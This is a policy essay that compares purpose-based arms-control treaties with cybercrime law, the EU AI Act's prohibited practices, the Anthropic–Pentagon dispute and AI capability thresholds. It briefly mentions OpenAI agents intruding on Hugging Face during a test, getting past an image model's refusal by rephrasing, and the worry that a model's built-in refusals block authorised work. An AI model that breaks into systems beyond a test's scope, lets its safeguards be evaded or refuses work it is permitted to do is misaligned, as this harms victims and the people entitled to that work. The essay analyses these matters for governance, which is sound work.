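The Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons by both capability and purpose. Under Article II, as published by the OPCW, the organisation that implements the treaty, a chemical is toxic if its action on the body can kill, incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. That includes chlorine, many pesticides and many other chemicals in ordinary trade. Toxic chemicals and their precursors, the ingredients from which they can be made, count as weapons unless their holder intends them for permitted purposes and "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes".

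The convention lists permitted purposes rather than forbidden ones, so it prohibits hostile uses even if the drafters did not foresee them. The permitted purposes are peaceful work such as industry, farming and medicine; protection against toxic chemicals; military purposes that do not depend on toxicity; and law enforcement. The same substance can be lawful in one setting and unlawful in another. As the OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains, police may use tear gas against rioters, but an army may not use it as a method of warfare.

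The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has 189 parties according to UNODA, takes the same approach. Under Article I, the parties may never develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. Both conventions define banned hardware by its design. The chemical treaty covers shells and spray tanks "specifically designed" to harm people with toxic chemicals, and the biological treaty covers equipment designed for hostile use. The ICRC's *The Biological Weapons Convention* says that few items would meet the American reading of the biological test, which requires an item's design to show a forbidden use. A crop sprayer, for example, can spread germs as well as pesticide.

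The words "types and quantities" matter because nobody can inspect an intention. They require a stock of chemicals to fit the purpose its holder claims. A government that stockpiled 500 tonnes of the nerve agent sarin, sincerely intending only to test gas masks, would still breach the convention because such tests need only tiny amounts. The treaty sets numerical thresholds for the most dangerous chemicals. A state's main permitted facility for making them may not produce more than one tonne in total, while a laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine need not declare the chemicals at all.

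### One chemical, two stocks

Thiodiglycol is a solvent used in inks and a precursor of mustard gas, which burns the skin and lungs. The convention's annex places it in the second of three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with little or no peaceful use. According to the Arms Control Association's *Updating the CWC*, Schedules 2 and 3 cover chemicals with considerable peaceful uses as well as weapons uses, and Schedule 3 holds those that industry uses most widely. Singapore Customs (2025) lists printing ink and ballpoint pen fluid among the civil products made with scheduled chemicals.

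A site that makes, processes or consumes more than one tonne of a Schedule 2 precursor in a year must declare its activity, and the OPCW may inspect it if the amount exceeds ten tonnes. For Schedule 3 chemicals, a site must declare production above 30 tonnes a year and may be inspected above 200 tonnes, according to the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance notes* (2025). British companies must also report their suppliers and customers, and anyone who knowingly gives false information commits a crime.

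A factory that uses 12 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year to make ink would have to declare the quantity, the purpose and the capacity of its plant. Inspectors could visit up to twice a year, at times the factory cannot predict. They would read the delivery records, trace the thiodiglycol through production and take samples to check for undeclared scheduled chemicals. If the factory is innocent, they would find that 12 tonnes came in, nearly all of it went into ink, and the customers are real.

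A second factory also declares 12 tonnes for ink, but its sales account for only three. The owner cannot say where the other nine went, and a sample from one of the reaction vessels contains traces of mustard gas. The thiodiglycol in the two factories' tanks is chemically identical, but inspectors can tell the stocks apart because an honest business uses up its solvent, and its deliveries, products and waste are consistent with that use.

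The tonnage thresholds determine only who must report and whom the OPCW may inspect. A group that keeps 900 kilograms of thiodiglycol to make mustard gas has a chemical weapon under Article II, even though the amount is too small to require a declaration. Staying below the threshold does make the group much less likely to be caught.

### Why the criterion outlasts lists

The schedules list chemicals for the OPCW to monitor, but the annex states that they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". Chlorine is not on any schedule because industry uses it so widely, but an attacker who releases it to hurt people has used a chemical weapon, as The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* points out when discussing the 2018 attack on Douma in Syria.

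The Soviet Union developed the Novichok nerve agents during the Cold War. None of them was on the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules of controlled chemicals in March 2018, when somebody used one in the English city of Salisbury against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy. It was still a chemical weapon under the treaty because it was not intended for a permitted purpose. If the treaty had banned only listed substances, a government could have legally stockpiled Novichoks until the parties added them to the list.

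The first update to the annex took almost 20 months. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed an addition on 16 October 2018, according to the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). Russia objected at first but changed its position once the others accepted a proposal of its own, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*. The parties adopted both proposals by consensus in November 2019, and the changes took effect on 7 June 2020. They used the convention's quick procedure for technical changes. A full amendment fails if a single party votes against it.

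Listing the agents was still worthwhile because it brought them under the convention's strictest rules on declaration and verification, according to Costanzi Research, the site of a chemist who studies the schedules. But the new entries left out one branch of the Novichok family, apparently the one used to poison the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in August 2020. A longer list also does little to constrain a government that is willing to deceive inspectors, and UNIDIR (2022), the UN's disarmament research institute, asked whether the amendment had solved the underlying compliance problems or only masked them for a time.

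Alexei Navalny died in a Russian prison in 2024. The *Joint Statement by the UK, Sweden, France, Germany and The Netherlands* (2026), published by Britain's foreign ministry, reports that samples from his body contained epibatidine, a toxin found in South American poison dart frogs, and accuses Russia of breaching the chemical and biological weapons conventions. Russia has claimed that he died of natural causes. The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules name only two toxins, ricin and saxitoxin, so a treaty that banned only listed chemicals would not cover epibatidine. The general purpose criterion covers it whoever is right about Navalny's death, but cannot establish who administered the toxin.

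### Inspectors for chemicals, none for germs

Besides routine visits, any party to the chemical convention may demand a challenge inspection of a site in another party's territory. The OPCW's Executive Council, a body of member states, can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority vote within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. The inspected state may still protect secrets unrelated to the treaty by negotiating with the inspectors over what they can see. The treaty makes this a strong power, but no government used it in the convention's first 25 years.

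The biological convention has no inspectorate to verify what its parties declare or do. A party that suspects another can consult it or ask the Security Council to investigate, where a permanent member can veto the request. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then secretly ran a very large biological weapons programme, which President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. Governments later negotiated a protocol on verification, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that the measures would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching violators.

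That argument was partly self-serving, but quantity does reveal less in biology than in chemistry. A country that wants to fight a war with mustard gas needs tonnes of precursor. Bacteria multiply, so a vial properly kept for vaccine research may be enough to start a weapons programme. Inspectors would have to look at equipment, staff and records instead, and a vaccine plant has much the same equipment as a weapons plant. The two conventions apply nearly the same criterion, but inspectors could measure much less under the biological one.

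### Hacking tools in criminal law

Cybercrime treaties already apply a purpose test to software. The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001 requires its parties to punish offences such as breaking into a computer, intercepting data and sabotaging a system. Under Article 6, each party must also make it a crime to produce, sell, import or distribute a program "designed or adapted primarily" for those offences, if the person acts without right and intends somebody to use it for one of these offences. Possessing such a program with the same intent is also a crime.

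The word "primarily" was a compromise. According to the convention's explanatory report, some drafters wanted to cover only tools made exclusively or specifically for crime, but others thought prosecutors could rarely prove that. Covering every tool and relying on intent alone seemed too broad. The drafters settled on tools objectively designed mainly for crime, and expected this to usually exclude dual-use programs.

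Article 6 also covers passwords and other access codes. It has a weak equivalent of "types and quantities", since a party may require that a person possess a certain number of items before possession becomes a crime. That makes sense for passwords, because holding 10,000 strangers' passwords is suspicious, but much less sense for programs, because one copy is enough to carry out an attack.

The article creates no liability where the purpose is not to commit an offence, "such as for the authorised testing or protection of a computer system". Parties may opt out of most of the article, but they must still punish the sale or distribution of passwords intended for use in crime. Article 11 of the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, closely follows the article, including the exception for non-criminal purposes.

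In 2000 Eugene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, and other security specialists warned that the draft Budapest Convention could make it a crime to write and share the software that defenders use to test their own systems. The same program can be used to attack a system and to test whether the attack works. More than a hundred researchers raised similar concerns about the UN treaty in an open letter in early 2024. Many of them look for flaws in products without asking the manufacturer and report what they find, and they fear that a prosecutor will read "authorised" as excluding them.

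The text gives them a reasonable answer, because authorised testing is only an example of a lawful purpose and the prosecution must prove criminal intent. But researchers are tried under national statutes, which can be wider. British law, for instance, also covers someone who supplies a tool believing that it is likely to be used in an offence. Germany's statute of 2007 alarmed researchers so much that some took their tools offline. In 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court narrowed it, holding that a program's mere suitability for crime was not enough and that its maker's criminal aim had to be outwardly visible. Researchers had two years of uncertainty before they got that answer. (Export controls on intrusion software, which restrict shipment rather than possession, have drawn similar complaints.)

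Article 6 is narrower than the general purpose criterion when applied to the AI model that is very good at finding flaws in software. The model's developer did not design it primarily for crime, so the article does not cover the hospital engineer who uses it for repairs. It also does not cover the criminal who keeps an unmodified copy for extortion, because the clause on possession applies to the same class of tools as the clause on sale. His intent matters under Article 6 only once he adapts the model or builds an attack program around it, although other criminal laws may apply to him sooner.

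### A general purpose criterion for AI models

Following the chemical convention, drafters could extend the rule to the criminal's unmodified copy by making the holder's purpose decisive:

> No party shall develop, acquire, keep or transfer an AI model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software, or allow anyone under its jurisdiction to do so, except for purposes this treaty permits and only if the type and number of models are consistent with those purposes.

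Research, ordinary commerce and protecting computers would be permitted purposes, but breaking into a computer without its owner's permission would not. The clause about what the model can do corresponds to toxicity in the definition of chemical weapons. Without that clause, anyone with a model that writes recipes would have to show a lawful purpose. But a model's abilities are much harder to measure than toxicity.

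Under a test of the holder's purpose, the engineer may keep the model and the criminal may not. Whether the military unit may keep it depends on whether the treaty permits national defence. The chemical convention has no national defence exception for attacks because most governments had decided by the 1990s that they could do without chemical weapons, whereas few have decided the same about cyberattacks.

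It is harder to find evidence of purpose. The number of copies of a model's weights is almost no evidence, because one copy is enough for an attack. Anyone who has that copy can make a thousand more for the price of storage, whereas growing bacteria takes time and a growth medium. A cloud company may also hold thousands of copies just to serve customers in different cities.

An inspector also cannot account for a model as she could for the solvent at the ink factory, where solvent that had gone into ink was no longer available for mustard gas. Using a model does not use it up or change its weights, so a model used to repair hospital software all day can still be used for attacks that night. A complete record of lawful work therefore does not show that the holder has done nothing else with the model.

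The owner of a chemical stock or an AI model can change his intent after acquiring it. The chemical convention covers this change by banning parties from keeping weapons as well as making them, so a lawful stock becomes unlawful once its owner decides to make poison gas from it. He then has to process the chemicals, store the product safely and fill munitions, and each step takes time and may attract attention. The holder of a model may need only to type a different instruction, so an honest declaration of purpose is weak evidence of what he will intend a few months later.

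The scale on which somebody runs a model is one possible substitute for quantity. The hospital engineer needs little computing power to check one institution's software, so an outsider might reasonably question a small company that was running thousands of copies around the clock. This could help against very large campaigns. The 1,200 agents in OpenAI's evaluation of July 2026 would have stood out at an ordinary hospital, but not at OpenAI, which runs far more computing for its customers every day. Scale would be less useful for detecting a criminal who wants to extort money from one hospital, since that takes hardly more computing power than the engineer's work.

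The draft would still require states to punish the criminal before he attacks anyone, but prosecutors would have to rely on evidence from outside the model, such as his ransom note.

### Evidence outside the weights

Evidence from a model's development, such as its training data and the behaviour its developer rewarded, can reveal its purpose. Records of past break-ins prove little by themselves, because defenders use them too, but a reward for destroying a victim's backups is hard to explain as protection. A rule that covered models "adapted primarily" for attacks could rely on such evidence. However, the developer can delete the data when training ends, so the evidence lasts only if the developer has to keep records or inspectors are present during development.

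Specialised tools fit the criterion better than the model does. The criminal still has to write or buy software that picks targets, enters their networks, encrypts their files and collects the ransom. This combined software has few legitimate uses, even if the model that directs it has many. Article 6 would cover both the software and the stolen passwords without any change. But a capable model can write most of the software on request, so the criminal may not have it until shortly before the attack.

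For chemical and biological weapons, governments can control the materials and facilities that an attacker needs to act on a model's output. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention already apply to the materials, whether a person or a model wrote the instructions. Ministers at the 2024 Seoul AI summit suggested this when they linked AI's ability to help produce weapons to both treaties, according to the Centre for Future Generations. The think tank adds that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons must prevent chemical weapons whether or not AI assists their makers, but doubts that such bodies have the expertise to assess a general-purpose model.

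An AI model's expertise would hardly matter for mustard gas, because a person following its instructions would still have to buy thiodiglycol, an ink solvent, or something like it, and suppliers, customs officers and OPCW inspectors know what to look for. A model that proposed an unlisted poison would weaken the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, but the general purpose criterion would still prohibit using that poison as a weapon. This approach is weaker for biological weapons, because a small, lawful stock can grow and no international inspector has a right to visit the laboratory.

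## What lists of prohibited AI uses achieve

Governments that prohibit anything in AI have mostly banned specific applications rather than adopting a general test of purpose. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) examined the rules of twenty jurisdictions that have no frontier developer, counting the EU as one. It found that their prohibitions address what somebody does with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do.

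### The ten prohibitions in the AI Act

The most detailed list is Article 5 of the EU's AI Act. Its first eight entries have applied since 2 February 2025. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* added two more, which apply from 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. The table summarises all ten, using the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu for the first eight.

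| Forbidden practice | Main conditions and exceptions |
|---|---|
| Manipulating people with subliminal or deceptive techniques | Only if it distorts their behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm |
| Exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation | The same test of distortion and harm |
| Social scoring | Only if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting, or to treatment out of proportion to the behaviour |
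| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | Only if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality |
| Building face recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images | None |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Allowed for medical or safety reasons |
| Sorting people by biometric data to infer race, politics, religion or sexuality | Does not cover labelling lawfully acquired data, or some police work |
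| Real-time biometric identification by police in public places | Allowed for three purposes, with prior authorisation |
| Making realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without consent | Suppliers are liable only if this is the system's purpose, or if it is foreseeable and safeguards are inadequate; users only if they do it on purpose |
| Making child sexual abuse material | The same tests, with room for police work and safety testing |

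Nine of the ten prohibitions in Article 5 of the EU AI Act forbid supplying the system as well as using it, though people usually describe the article as a list of uses. The exception is real-time remote biometric identification by police, where only the use is forbidden.

The Act directly binds everyone in its scope in all 27 member states, without further legislation. A company that breaches Article 5 can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, the Act's highest tier of fines, according to *Chapter II*, an online guide to the prohibitions. Enforcement has been slow. National authorities do most of it, and the 2026 regulation acknowledges delays in setting up governance at national level, so the maximum fine is a poor guide to how often companies will be fined.

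Three exclusions matter as much as the list of prohibited uses. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a company operates them. It also excludes research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, except testing in real-world conditions. Finally, it imposes no duties on people who use a system privately and not for work.

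### UNESCO, the Council of Europe and the call for red lines

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which its 193 member states adopted in November 2021, has a much shorter list. It asks that nobody use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. It makes no exception for armies or intelligence services, so its wording is broader than that of Article 5. But the Recommendation is soft law. UNESCO asks members to report on what they have done, but no one can penalise them for doing nothing.

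The Recommendation does not define "social scoring" or "mass surveillance". The AI Act permits a bank to score customers on their repayments and use the score only for loans, because the score is used in the same setting the data came from and the treatment is proportionate. It is unclear whether the Recommendation would count that as social scoring. Article 5 of the Act does not list mass surveillance. Its closest entries are the bans on scraping faces and on live identification by police, and a government could watch its population closely without doing either, for instance by using AI to read everyone's messages.

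The Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention does not list prohibited uses. Article 16 requires each party to assess the need for a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This duty legally binds states that ratify, but a party that makes the assessment honestly and decides to ban nothing has complied. The convention does not cover national defence. Parties also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, though they must still respect international human rights law. Enforcement consists mainly of reports to a conference of the parties. Schwab and colleagues note that eleven states from outside the Council took part in the negotiations, five of them Latin American and none African.

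More than 200 scientists, former politicians and other public figures launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations in September 2025 and urged governments to agree on international prohibitions by the end of 2026. The call has no legal force, and its organisers offered examples of possible red lines without insisting on any. Some of the examples are uses, such as delegating nuclear launch decisions to AI, killing people with autonomous weapons, or mass surveillance. Others concern the system itself and would forbid developers to build one that can copy itself without human authorisation or that people cannot shut down after losing control of it.

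Writing about red lines often mixes rules on uses with rules on capabilities. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* quotes a definition of red lines as "specific, non-negotiable prohibitions on certain AI behaviors or AI uses". A ban on delegating nuclear launch decisions restricts a use, while a ban on self-copying systems restricts a capability or its development and needs a test for when a system has crossed the line. In August 2026, Schwab and colleagues still treated an international agreement on prohibited capabilities as something for the future.

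### What a list can do

The simplest benefit of a list is a shared standard. A software company in Lisbon and a school in Tallinn can read the same sentence and learn that neither may sell or use a system that infers pupils' emotions from their faces to detect boredom. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that most red lines for AI come from soft law or self-regulation, and calls the AI Act the first law to set them. The shared standard is much weaker outside the EU, since governments that agree on the words "mass surveillance" may mean quite different things by them.

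A list can also bind suppliers, and this is probably how Article 5 has most of its effect. As Orrick's *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on the Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) explains, a company places a system on the market when it first makes the system available in the EU, whether paid or free, through an API, a cloud service or a download. This includes foreign companies. The Act exempts many systems released under open-source licences, but not from Article 5.

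The new ban on intimate images covers general-purpose systems as well as apps built to make such images. The seller of a "nudification" app, which turns ordinary photographs into nude ones, breaches the ban by offering it for sale, because producing such images is the app's purpose. A general image generator has no such purpose, so its provider would not be covered by a rule limited, like the laser protocol's, to what is "specifically designed" for the prohibited use. The 2026 regulation adds a second test, under which the provider is also in breach if the system's design, training or capabilities make such images "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and if the system lacks adequate safeguards. If anyone can get a nude picture of a colleague by rephrasing a refused request, the provider has to close that gap or withdraw the system.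 The provider may still develop the underlying ability, and it complies if its safeguards match the state of the art and demonstrably work.

A teenager who makes such a picture of a classmate at home is outside the ban because the Act does not cover private use, so his case is left to national criminal law. The list does cover the app he used, which is arguably more useful than covering him, since one supplier may have a million customers.

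This approach would only partly work for the model that finds software flaws. A provider can refuse requests for nude pictures of real people, or ask for proof of the person's consent, and lose little legitimate business. If it refused every request for a working attack, it would also turn away the hospital engineer and independent security researchers.

Written prohibitions also give courts and regulators something to enforce. The 2026 regulation allows prosecutors to bring criminal charges for the same conduct, as long as nobody is punished twice for it, and leaves national remedies for victims in place. A victim who sues the maker of a nudification app can point to the rule the maker broke, which is easier than arguing from general principles about what a careful company would have done.

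Finally, lists win agreement easily. The European Commission originally proposed bans in four areas, according to *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), an academic study of Article 5: subliminal manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable groups, social scoring, and real-time biometric identification by police. Data protection bodies and campaign groups pressed for more, and the final Act had twice as many entries. The two latest additions went through even faster. The European Parliament and the member states' governments had both proposed adding sexualised deepfakes by April 2026, when AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) appeared, and the regulation that added the new bans is dated 8 July. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, accepts that the harms are real but criticises lawmakers for rushing the bans through the wrong procedure.

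Governments can agree on each prohibition fairly easily because it restricts only those who want that particular use, and few companies will defend nudification in public. Exclusions also make agreement easier. The AI Act would have faced much stronger opposition from the governments that had to approve it if it had applied to armies and intelligence services. All of UNESCO's members accepted a ban on mass surveillance, but they gave up very little by doing so because nobody will check whether they comply.

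### Real-time biometric identification, from definition to evasion

Police identification was one of the most disputed entries in Article 5 and is now the longest. The Act defines remote biometric identification as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a database. This excludes unlocking a phone with one's own face. Identification is "real-time" if the system captures, compares and identifies without significant delay. The ban applies when police, or someone acting for them, use a real-time remote system in a place open to the public.

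Suppose that police in a European city want to find a murder suspect by connecting face recognition software to the cameras at the central station. The Act allows live identification for three purposes:

- searching for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing persons
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
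- finding a suspect in one of the serious crimes listed in an annex, if the maximum sentence is at least four years.

The third purpose covers the murder suspect if the country has passed a law allowing such searches. Before they start, the police must assess the effects on fundamental rights, register the system in an EU database and get permission from a judge or an independent authority. The permission may cover only the time and area that are strictly necessary. In an emergency, the police may start at once and request permission within 24 hours. If permission is refused, they must stop immediately and delete the results. They may use the system only to confirm the suspect's identity, although the software still has to scan everyone else who walks through the station.

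These are serious safeguards, but there are at least three ways around them. The first is to delay the identification. If the police record the station all day and run the comparison overnight, the identification is probably no longer real-time. A ten-minute pause would not be enough, because the definition includes "limited short delays" to prevent evasion, but the Act does not specify when a delay becomes significant. Delayed identification is lawful, subject to the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which the 2026 regulation postponed. For someone who attended a demonstration, it may make little difference whether the police learned her name that afternoon or the next morning.

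The second way is for an intelligence service to run the same search exclusively for national security, which the Act does not cover. According to a recital (an explanatory paragraph at the start of the Act), in the version reproduced by DATUREX, this exemption holds even for a system sold for civilian or police work. The third is for someone other than the police to run the search. A shopping centre that scans its visitors for known shoplifters on its own account is not doing police work, so the ban does not apply, though data protection law may still prohibit the scanning. The ban would apply if the centre were working on behalf of the police.

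An outsider would have trouble telling lawful use from unlawful use, because the cameras, software and database are the same in both. Similarly, an armed drone looks the same before and after an update removes its approval step. The system's logs would show when each comparison took place, but the police keep them. National authorities report on live identification every year, but their reports leave out sensitive operational data and depend on what the police have told them.

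### What a list does not reach

Schwab and colleagues conclude that enforcement "waits on harm" when prohibitions address conduct. This is somewhat too strong for Article 5, because the seller of a nudification app is in breach before anyone has made a picture. But the list applies only once a system reaches the market or somebody uses it. Until then a developer may train any model it likes, and the 2026 regulation states that its new bans should not prevent providers from developing the technical ability. This is reasonable for intimate images, since the harm comes from the pictures, but it would work poorly for a model that thieves could steal from the laboratory and use in an attack the same day.

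Lists also miss much of what states do in secret. The AI Act and the Council of Europe convention exclude most of it, and UNESCO has no means of detecting it. According to EDRi, European companies may still export systems that are prohibited inside the EU. A foreign police force can therefore buy such a system from a European supplier.

A list covers only what its drafters thought of. The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024 without an entry on intimate deepfakes, and a later ban on them applies only from December 2026. In the meantime, as AlgorithmWatch points out, existing rules such as the EU's Digital Services Act mainly dealt with the spread of such pictures on platforms, not their creation. Article 5 of the AI Act has no equivalent of the Chemical Weapons Convention's general purpose criterion to fill such gaps. Adding one would be difficult, because a company facing a fine of 7% of its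 turnover can fairly demand to know in advance what is forbidden, and a ban on "other seriously harmful uses" would be too vague for that.

The list covers only some unintended harm. The first two entries cover systems whose "objective, or the effect" is to distort people's behaviour, so a company can breach the second entry without meaning to harm anyone. Most of the other entries depend on what somebody uses the system for, and the new bans do not apply to a user who produces a forbidden picture by accident. None of the ten entries would have covered the Hugging Face intrusion, because Article 5 does not mention breaking into computers. If it had, OpenAI could have argued that its agents were taking part in a pre-release test, though the exception for real-world testing might have defeated that argument.

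### Company policies and the Anthropic dispute

AI companies keep their own lists of forbidden uses, in usage policies and in contracts with large customers. These lists bind only those who accept the terms, and the company can rewrite them. But a company can enforce its list in ways that no treaty body can, by training the model to refuse, filtering requests and cutting off customers. It can also apply its terms to armies and intelligence services, which lists in public law mostly don't cover. In 2026 Anthropic tried to apply its terms to the US Department of Defense.

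Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Thubron in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*. In later negotiations, Anthropic asked for assurances that its Claude models would not be used for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful uses. The talks failed, and in February 2026 President Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused the company of endangering national security. In early March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and Pentagon contractors now have to certify that they do not use Claude in military work. Thubron adds that Anthropic was reportedly the first American company to receive this label, which is more commonly associated with foreign adversaries.

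The government relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and it won in one and lost in the other. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a summary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that in August a federal court in California rejected the first designation. The court found that the designation was invalid under the statute and that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy.

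On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the question depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude that stop it from performing certain tasks. The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that the company would use such restrictions to block work the department considered necessary and authorised by contract.

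The evidence for that fear was fairly weak. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. The majority relied instead on Anthropic's control over training, updates it could in theory send out, and past refusals it had since resolved. In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that the statute does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

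On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision puts American firms at risk of punishment for refusing the department's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials supported the request. The government opposed it on 18 November, saying that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive. For now the department may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors'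 military work, but other federal agencies may still buy it.

Neither court decided whether the department may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Anthropic remains free to refuse such work, and under the California ruling the government may not punish it for criticising policy, but the company can still lose the department as a customer. A supplier's restriction on how a state uses its AI therefore lasts only as long as the state needs that supplier more than it wants the forbidden use, and that need is small when the state can buy a similar model elsewhere.

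If the September ruling stands, building a prohibition into a model can also count against the supplier. A contract clause depends on the customer's honesty, especially when the work is secret. Restrictions trained into the model are harder to ignore, but the majority treated them as a reason to exclude the company. Some other suppliers may therefore prefer to restrict uses only by contract.

The department's position also deserves some sympathy. Few people would want a company to decide during a war which lawful orders an army can carry out, and nobody elected Anthropic to make that decision. The company's terms were also narrower than they may sound, since a limit on domestic surveillance does not protect people outside the United States. Somebody would also have had to decide which weapons count as fully autonomous.

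The department asked for all lawful uses, and what is lawful depends partly on what the United States has agreed to. If the United States had joined a treaty prohibiting mass surveillance with AI, the department's request would not have covered that use, and Anthropic would have had less need to ask for its exclusion. No such treaty exists. The two binding texts that come closest, the AI Act and the Council of Europe convention, make their widest exceptions for defence and national security.

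## Capability thresholds and how they are measured

Unlike a list of forbidden uses, which applies to weak and strong models alike, a capability-based rule applies only once a system reaches a set level of ability, called a capability threshold. The Missile Technology Control Regime, for example, sets limits on payload and range, which engineers can check from a rocket's design. AI companies have set thresholds for their own models and tested the models against them, which provides some evidence of how well the method works for software.

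### From a harm to a pass mark

Whoever drafts a threshold has to settle five things. For the model that finds flaws in software, governments might proceed as follows:

1. They name a harm, such as ransom attacks that shut down hospitals in several countries at once.
2. They state the ability that would enable it: finding and exploiting unknown flaws in hospital software without an expert's help.
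3. They choose a test. Examiners give the model 40 programs with flaws that nobody has published, and a day to break into each.
4. They set a pass mark of ten successful attacks. (Passing is bad news here, because it means the model is dangerous enough for the rule to apply.)
5. They attach a consequence, for example that the developer must isolate the model and inform a regulator.

Each step can fail separately. A model that breaks into nine programs in a day falls below the threshold of ten, which is itself arbitrary, but it might break into 20 in a week, and a patient criminal could easily wait that long. Another model might break into all 40 programs and still be stopped by a hospital's other defences, if the test left those out.

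OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company tracks an ability only if it can measure that ability and describe a plausible path from it to such a harm. The harm must also be one that people could not have caused in the same way with the tools of about 2021. The three areas that qualified were biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI.

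### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

In cybersecurity, a model reaches OpenAI's High level if it removes the bottlenecks that limit attacks today, for example by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-protected target or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws useful to attackers. It reaches the Critical level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal.

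Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches the High capability level needs safeguards before release. A model that reaches the Critical level also needs them during development, and the 2025 version committed OpenAI to halting further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. A critique from that year, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the High level vague and noted that AI might help human attackers enormously before it automated anything. It also said the Critical level sounded extremely high. GPT-6 Astra reached that level less than 17 months after OpenAI published the wording.

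OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence for that decision. The company's newer test contains only 20 recent flaws, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, so a few lucky attempts can change the score considerably. Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it found previously unknown flaws in both. It combined the browser flaws into an attack that ran commands on the computer as soon as someone opened a file. In the operating system, it turned an ordinary user's access into full control.

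These results are more persuasive than a benchmark score, but the first Critical condition requires "many" systems, and OpenAI described expert attacks on only one browser and one operating system. OpenAI may have had more evidence, or it may have relied on the second condition. The framework permits either, because only the automated tests have pass marks fixed in advance ("indicative thresholds"). OpenAI's leaders make the final decision by judging all the evidence, after a recommendation from an internal advisory group. This is a sensible way to run a company, but two governments could argue for years over whether two systems are "many".

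By mid-August OpenAI was also rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The timing alone was not suspicious, because the 2025 version had said it would be updated before any model reached Critical. But OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests, judged the results and could change the consequences. The framework also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI says so publicly and remains more protective than the rival. A treaty that also bound the rival could remove some of the pressure behind that clause.

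### Anthropic's levels for chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers significant help with known weapons for people with only basic technical training, and CB-2 covers help with novel weapons that could do far more damage. The table of contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for novel weapons and another for the automation of AI research.

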